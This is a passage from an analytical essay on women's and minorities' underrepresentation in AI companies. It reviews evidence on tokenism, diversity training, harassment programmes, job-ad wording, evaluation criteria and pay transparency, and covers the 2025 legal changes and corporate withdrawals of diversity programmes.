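Like harassment, isolation connects the pipeline and workplace explanations, because underrepresentation that began in schools can sustain itself at work. An employer can reduce isolation without waiting for schools to change, for example by placing its few women on the same teams. The firm that Linos and colleagues studied could have done this during its recruits' first three months, when it controlled their assignments.

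The evidence that AI employers hire people for display is anecdotal, and there has been no test like the one on boards. Some facts suggest that it isn't a general practice. A company that wanted to show off its women would presumably give them its most prominent jobs, but women hold only 13% of top AI posts at AI companies. Most firms at the recruiting sessions Wynn and Correll studied also didn't have a woman engineer explain the technology, although a room full of students was an ideal place to display one. Employers may have become more conscious of appearances since those sessions in 2012 and 2013, and some applicants fear that a company wants them as tokens.

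A 13% average does not rule out display either. If top teams have eight members, it could mean one woman on nearly every team, or several women on a few teams and none on the rest. If sex played no part in appointments, about 33% of such teams would have no women, 39% would have one and 28% would have two or more. If much more than 39% had exactly one, that would suggest that companies were appointing one woman and then stopping. Anyone with a list of AI companies' executives could make this comparison with the method Chang and colleagues applied to boards.

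## Evaluations of diversity programmes

Technology companies have spent years running programmes to recruit and keep more women and ethnic minorities. West and colleagues complain that these programmes mostly pay for outreach, which brings people towards the industry, and do not address what happens to them once they arrive. A Google employee put it more strongly to a journalist after the 2018 walkout: "I feel like I'm leading young girls and boys to the slaughter."

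West and colleagues cite a survey of charitable giving by 32 technology companies. Of the roughly $500 million the companies gave in 2017, about $25 million went towards correcting the gender imbalance, and $335,000, or about $10,500 per company, went to outreach to women and girls of colour.

These sums seem too small to quite fit the complaint that companies paid for outreach to avoid changing themselves. They also count only donations, not whatever the companies spent on their own recruiting, training and mentoring. The response to proposals that would have bound executives is better evidence of reluctance to change. In 2018 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal, backed by employees, to tie executive pay to the company's diversity goals. Apple's board called a plan to speed up the recruitment of a more diverse board and senior management "unduly burdensome and not necessary".

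In *On Being Included* (2012), a book about diversity work in universities, Sara Ahmed argued that diversity initiatives often act as publicity, improving an organisation's image while inequality continues. West and colleagues illustrate this with a former Facebook employee's remark that some of the company's buildings had more "Black Lives Matter" posters than Black people.

If Ahmed is right about a programme, companies that adopt it should see little change in the makeup of their staff. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020), a review of research on these programmes, sorts the most widely used ones into four types: affirmative action, personnel practices aimed at particular groups, diversity training, and measures for accountability and transparency.

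### Before and after at 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared seven diversity programmes at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took staff numbers from the yearly EEO-1 forms, to which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission gave them access. Interviewers then telephoned each workplace to ask which programmes it had run and when each began.

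The method compares each workplace with itself before and after a programme begins, and compares that change with the change at workplaces without the programme. Suppose women's share of managers at a factory rises from 20% to 26% after it sets up a diversity committee, while the share at factories without one rises from 20% to 23% over the same years. The estimated effect of the committee is three percentage points, not six. If a company has always treated women well, that doesn't distort the result, because it was equally true before the committee existed.

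The table gives each group's average share of managers when workplaces adopted a programme, and the share Kalev and colleagues estimate with the programme in place.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | no clear change | 2.4% → 2.5% |
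| Mentoring | no clear change | 1.7% → 2.1% | no clear change |
| Networking groups | 19.3% → 20.6% | no clear change | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | no clear change | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | 1.7% → 1.6% | no clear change |

Committees, diversity staff and affirmative action plans (in which an employer compares its staff with the labour market every year and sets goals) brought the broadest gains. Each makes somebody responsible for checking progress. Kalev and colleagues think this is why they worked, because managers with production targets tend to neglect a goal that nobody is responsible for. Training, which tries to reduce managers' bias by telling them about it, achieved almost nothing. It was the most common programme that the government did not require. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces used it, while 19% had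 a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff.

Training and mentoring worked better in workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. There, training raised the odds that a manager was a white woman by about 7%, and mentoring raised the odds that a manager was a Black woman by about 35%. Elsewhere, neither had a clear effect on these groups.

These percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. The average workplace had about 700 employees and roughly 87 managers. A diversity committee would have added nearly three white women to those managers, but only about one Black woman for every three such workplaces, even though that is a rise of almost 30% in Black women's share.

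In the same analysis, recruitment aimed at women and minorities raised the odds for all three groups by 10% to 14%, about as much as full-time diversity staff did. West and colleagues recommend more of it, but supporters of the pipeline explanation could also cite the result, because such recruitment is a form of outreach. White women's and Black men's odds also rose by about 8% after a government audit of the kind that President Trump ended in January 2025.

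These findings are observational, since employers chose their own programmes. Comparing a workplace with itself over time doesn't rule out a change in management's attitudes. A new chief executive who wants more women managers may set up a committee and also promote women personally, and the comparison would attribute the whole increase to the committee. The programmes' starting dates depend on personnel managers' records and memories, though the results held when Kalev and colleagues used only data from 1990 onwards.

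It is also unclear how well the results transfer to AI companies. The EEO-1 forms put everyone above the lowest level of supervisor into a single category, so the gains may have been entirely in junior management, and the results don't cover engineers. Black women lost ground after manufacturers, including makers of computers and electronics, adopted affirmative action plans, but gained ground in service companies.

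### Harassment training and complaints procedures

Folke and Rickne suggested training bystanders to take harassment more seriously. In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) found some support for this idea, and also found that two more common measures may do harm. They used the same kind of data as before, from 805 companies over 32 years. They counted women managers, reasoning that women often quit after someone harasses them. They didn't count complaints because these rise when harassment gets worse but also when employees start to trust the procedure.

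The number of women managers rose after companies trained managers to look for signs of trouble and step in. It fell after companies trained all employees in which behaviour was forbidden, and after they set up formal grievance procedures. Dobbin and Kalev think that the first kind of training treats managers as allies of the victims, while the second treats men as suspects and makes them resentful. They also cite surveys in which people who used grievance procedures often suffered retaliation and were rarely satisfied with the outcome. Microsoft upheld one of 118 complaints of gender discrimination, which shows how people who complain could end up dissatisfied.

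These companies also chose their programmes, and the choice is a bigger problem here because a company may set up a grievance procedure in response to serious harassment. Women may then leave because of the harassment rather than the procedure.

The number of women managers is also a crude measure of a programme's effect on harassment. If harassment drives out about five in every 100 victims within three years, as Folke and Rickne's figures suggest, halving the proportion of women who are harassed from 10% to 5% would prevent about one woman in 400 from leaving in that time. A noticeable change in the number of women managers therefore suggests that these programmes affect something besides whether victims quit, perhaps how willing male managers are to promote women.

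### An experiment with online training

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of choice by assigning the training at random. A large organisation with employees around the world invited 10,983 of them to take an hour-long online course, and 3,016 began it. Some of these got a course on stereotypes, which included a test of their own unconscious associations and practice in handling workplace situations. The rest got a course in the same style about listening to colleagues and making them feel safe to speak.

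In a questionnaire at the end, people who had taken the stereotypes course expressed more support for women. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average employee from the 50th percentile to the 56th. It came almost entirely from employees outside the United States, who had been less supportive to begin with. Some of them may simply have given the answers the course had just presented as correct.

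Over the following months, Chang and colleagues recorded how employees responded to three requests from the organisation that they had no reason to connect with the course. The requests were to nominate colleagues to meet for informal mentoring over coffee, to nominate colleagues for recognition, and to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new recruit, randomly either a man or a woman. The training did not significantly change how employees as a whole treated women on any of the three.

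The training did change some groups' behaviour. American women who took the course nominated more women for coffee, about one extra nomination for every five participants, mostly because they used the scheme to meet senior colleagues. American employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for recognition. Chance could explain some of these results. If training had no effect and researchers tested three behaviours in four separate groups, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one result looking significant. The coffee result for American women is too strong to explain this way (p = 0.001), but chance could explain women's preference for telephoning a female recruit (p = 0.047).

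The training therefore encouraged people who already supported women, and some of them used it to help their own careers. It did little to change men's behaviour, which West and colleagues want companies to address. Diversity training in general may work less well than this course did, because the course was voluntary and only 27% of those invited took it. In Kalev and colleagues' study, 70% of the workplaces that trained their managers made the training compulsory. Compulsory courses reach people who would never volunteer, but may also annoy them. The experiment did not measure whom anyone hired or promoted.

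### The wording of job advertisements

Many American job advertisements say that the company is an equal opportunity employer. *Do equal employment opportunity statements encourage racial minorities?* (Leibbrandt and List, 2025) tested the effect of this statement by including it in only some advertisements, in ten American cities and with more than 2,000 job seekers. The statement did not make people from racial minorities more willing to apply, and in some cities it discouraged them.

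People often cite this experiment for a stronger conclusion than the published version justifies. In a 2018 working paper, Leibbrandt and List reported that equal opportunity statements discouraged minority applicants in general. They also surveyed job seekers and concluded that many feared being hired as tokens. The published version supports only the claim that the statements don't help and discourage minority applicants in some places.

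Other wording does make a difference. *Leader Signals and “Growth Mindset”*, by Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly varied a small part of the recruiting materials a Fortune 500 company sent to 5,000 prospective applicants. Several versions strongly affected the racial gap in applications for its high-profile jobs. This result, like that of the Peruvian coding programme that doubled its applications by changing its message, suggests that people respond to information about a job but ignore a sentence that nearly every employer uses. A company can therefore lose applicants through its own wording and then attribute the loss to the pipeline.

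HR Dive reports research in which applicants preferred measurable diversity goals, such as hiring 50% women or raising representation by 15%, and thought the companies that set them were more sincere. All these experiments deal with the first step of recruitment, so a company could attract more applicants from a group without hiring any of them.

### Clearer criteria and open pay figures

Shelley Correll, who studied recruiting sessions with Alison Wynn, has tried to change how companies make decisions. She reasons that ambiguity "opens the door to bias", according to the Clayman Institute's *Disparities in cultural alignment challenge women's career ambitions in tech*. A manager who must quickly rate "leadership potential" without a definition may rely on a picture of what leaders usually look like. Managers have less need to guess when they have a checklist of specific criteria.

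Correll calls her approach "small wins". The Clayman Institute's *The promise of "small wins"* describes how it was used at an internet company with more than 20,000 employees. Researchers first taught managers about bias, then used surveys and focus groups to find where the company's procedures allowed bias. Only 15% of women managers and 24% of men managers thought the performance criteria were objective. The researchers and managers then worked out clearer criteria together, on the theory that managers are more likely to use a tool they helped to make. Early data suggested that employees became more confident in the evaluations.

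A mid-sized technology company in the western United States introduced a new scorecard for managers to rate employees. Before the change, managers criticised 14% of women as "too aggressive" and 8% of men as "too soft", Stanford News (2017) reports. A year later, the figures were 0% and 1%. According to The Society Pages, managers had also been more likely to lower women's ratings than men's at the meetings where they compared scores. That difference was no longer significant after the change, and women later made up half of the entry-level engineers the company hired.

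This company was probably GoDaddy, which sells website names and was trying at the time to lose its reputation for sexism. Stanford University's *A ‘Small Wins’ Model for Overcoming Gender Bias Transforms the Workplace* reports that women's share of GoDaddy's senior leaders rose by seven percentage points to 33%, and that women received half of its promotions to vice president and above in 2018.

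The results are encouraging, but they come from one company before and after a change, with no similar company for comparison. A company trying to improve its image is likely to have changed several things at once, any of which might have brought in more women engineers. The disappearance of "too aggressive" is also hard to interpret, because managers may have stopped holding the opinion or only stopped writing it down. Researchers could test the scorecard's effect by giving it to a random half of a company's teams and then comparing promotions.

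Executives don't seem to favour this sort of change. The Clayman Institute describes a study of a technology company carrying out a gender equality plan. Its executives rarely attributed inequality to how the company hired, evaluated and promoted people. They preferred bias training, mentoring, and development courses for women, and left those procedures largely unchanged. The study covers only one company, but West and colleagues criticise this same approach.

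West and colleagues' first recommendation, that companies publish their pay by race and gender, has been partly tested in Denmark. A 2006 law required companies with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics broken down by gender. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2022) compared these companies with slightly smaller ones that were exempt. The pay gap narrowed by about two percentage points more at the companies that had to report, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that women are paid more. The companies did not choose whether to take part, which makes this stronger evidence than the comparisons of American workplaces.

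### Whether the programmes are fair and lawful

Other critics object that diversity programmes do too much. James Damore called Google's policies "unfair, divisive, and bad for business." When Black in AI announced its first workshop at the main machine learning conference, some researchers argued that the event would itself be discriminatory. Others say companies should look for "cognitive diversity", meaning differences in how people think, instead of counting women and minorities. West and colleagues answer that this ignores the history of discrimination against particular groups.

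The complaint about fairness has a basis, since a company has a limited number of management jobs. Kalev and colleagues estimate that white men's share of managers fell from 63.0% to 61.1% after a workplace set up a diversity committee, which is one or two fewer white men at an average workplace. Those men have a legitimate grievance if managers promoted weaker candidates to please the committee, but not if managers had been overlooking better-qualified women, because then the committee removed a bias that had favoured the men. Kalev and colleagues had no data on how good the managers were, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

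Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 3,091 federal contractors in which employers that set hiring goals hired more white women and Black people, but virtually none ever reached the goals. This is strong evidence against another criticism, that hiring goals work as quotas. However, programmes may hurt the people they are meant to help if colleagues assume that a woman got her job because of her sex. Kalev and colleagues discuss research that found such reactions among executives.

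The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to choose staff by race or sex. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that gave some weight to race or sex to correct a marked imbalance, provided they were temporary and did not shut other people out. In 2023 the court ruled against considering race in university admissions. The ruling did not cover employment, but it encouraged challenges to company programmes.

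The government's position changed sharply in 2025. The January order that ended the audits of federal contractors also required contractors to certify that they ran no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false statement could expose them to heavy penalties. In March guidance on discriminatory diversity programmes, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice warned against "unlawfully using quotas or otherwise 'balancing' a workforce" by race or sex, according to HR Dive. In April another order told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, which concern rules that look neutral but disadvantage a particular group. In June the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that white, male or heterosexual employees don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination case.

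In February 2026 the commission asked a court to make Nike hand over records for an investigation into whether its diversity programmes had discriminated against white workers.

Congress did not amend the Civil Rights Act, so most of these changes affected which cases the government pursues, not what the Act forbids. Programmes open only to certain groups carry the most legal risk, followed by numerical targets. West and colleagues' proposal to tie executives' bonuses to hiring from underrepresented groups would be risky now, because it gives managers a financial reason to consider race and sex. Clearer evaluation criteria and recruitment at more universities are much safer, since they exclude nobody. The measurable targets that applicants find most sincere are also the most likely to interest an investigator.

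### What companies have withdrawn

Some companies cut their diversity programmes before the government did. On 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump took office, Meta, which owns Facebook, told its staff that it was closing its diversity team and ending its equity training. It also dropped its "diverse slate" rule, which required managers to consider candidates from underrepresented groups for open jobs. Meta cited the changing legal and political landscape. It moved its chief diversity officer, who in 2016 had attributed underrepresentation to public education, to a job covering accessibility and employee engagement.

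In 2020, Google set a goal of raising underrepresented groups' share of its senior staff by 30% in five years. In February 2025, it told staff that it would stop setting targets for hiring from these groups. It said that it had to review its programmes because it was a government contractor, but it kept its employee groups. The same month, OpenAI replaced a web page on its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion with one about "building dynamic teams".

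| Company | Ended or changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Diversity team, "diverse slate" rule, equity training, yearly staff figures | Recruiting from a range of backgrounds |
| Google | Hiring targets, yearly staff figures | Employee groups |
| Microsoft | Yearly diversity report | Stories and videos about inclusion |
| OpenAI | Web page on its diversity commitment | Page on "dynamic teams" |
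| Apple | – | Diversity programmes, after a shareholder vote |

Apple is the clearest exception. In February 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to abolish its diversity programmes, with about 97% of votes against, though its chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company might have to make changes if the law changed.

By late 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all stopped publishing yearly figures on the race and gender of their staff. This may matter more than the loss of some of the programmes, such as training, which had little measurable effect. Journalists, applicants and researchers could use the published figures to compare employers, and West and colleagues wanted companies to publish more of them. The reports had serious faults, but without them outsiders will find it hard to measure the effect of everything else the companies dropped.

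Some of the outreach groups that companies had funded closed before Trump returned to office, so the 2025 orders cannot have caused their closure. Women Who Code, an American non-profit organisation with about 360,000 members in 145 countries, announced in April 2024 that it was closing because it had lost funding. Girls in Tech, a similar group, closed a few months later. Technology companies had been cutting jobs and budgets since 2022, and many had lost interest in the promises they made in 2020 after the police killing of George Floyd.

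Any effect on the makeup of staff will take time to appear. Suppose women are 30% of a company's staff, a tenth of staff leave and are replaced each year, and women's share of new recruits drops from 30% to 25%. Women's share of staff falls to 29.5% after one year and to about 28% after five. Figures for new recruits would show the change at once, but companies rarely publish them. LinkedIn's finding that women made up 26% of American AI hires in 2025 can't show a change because it covers only one year.

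Researchers could learn more by comparing companies that dropped a programme with similar ones that kept it, using figures from before and after. In AI, they could also repeat the survey by Abdulsalam and colleagues, which asked six questions about employers' diversity initiatives and closed in March 2024. Many respondents described programmes that their employers have since changed.

*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Conrad Miller, 2017) studied American workplaces that had to take affirmative action when they became federal contractors, and later stopped being contractors. Black employees' share of the staff rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the first five years under the rules, and kept growing at a similar pace after the rules no longer applied. Miller thinks the rules had pushed employers to get better at judging applicants, and that employers had no reason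 to give up a method that worked.

That is some reason to expect the withdrawals to do less damage than supporters of the programmes fear, at least where a company has already changed how it hires. But the workplaces Miller studied were free to continue their efforts after the obligation ended, whereas a company that does so now may be investigated.
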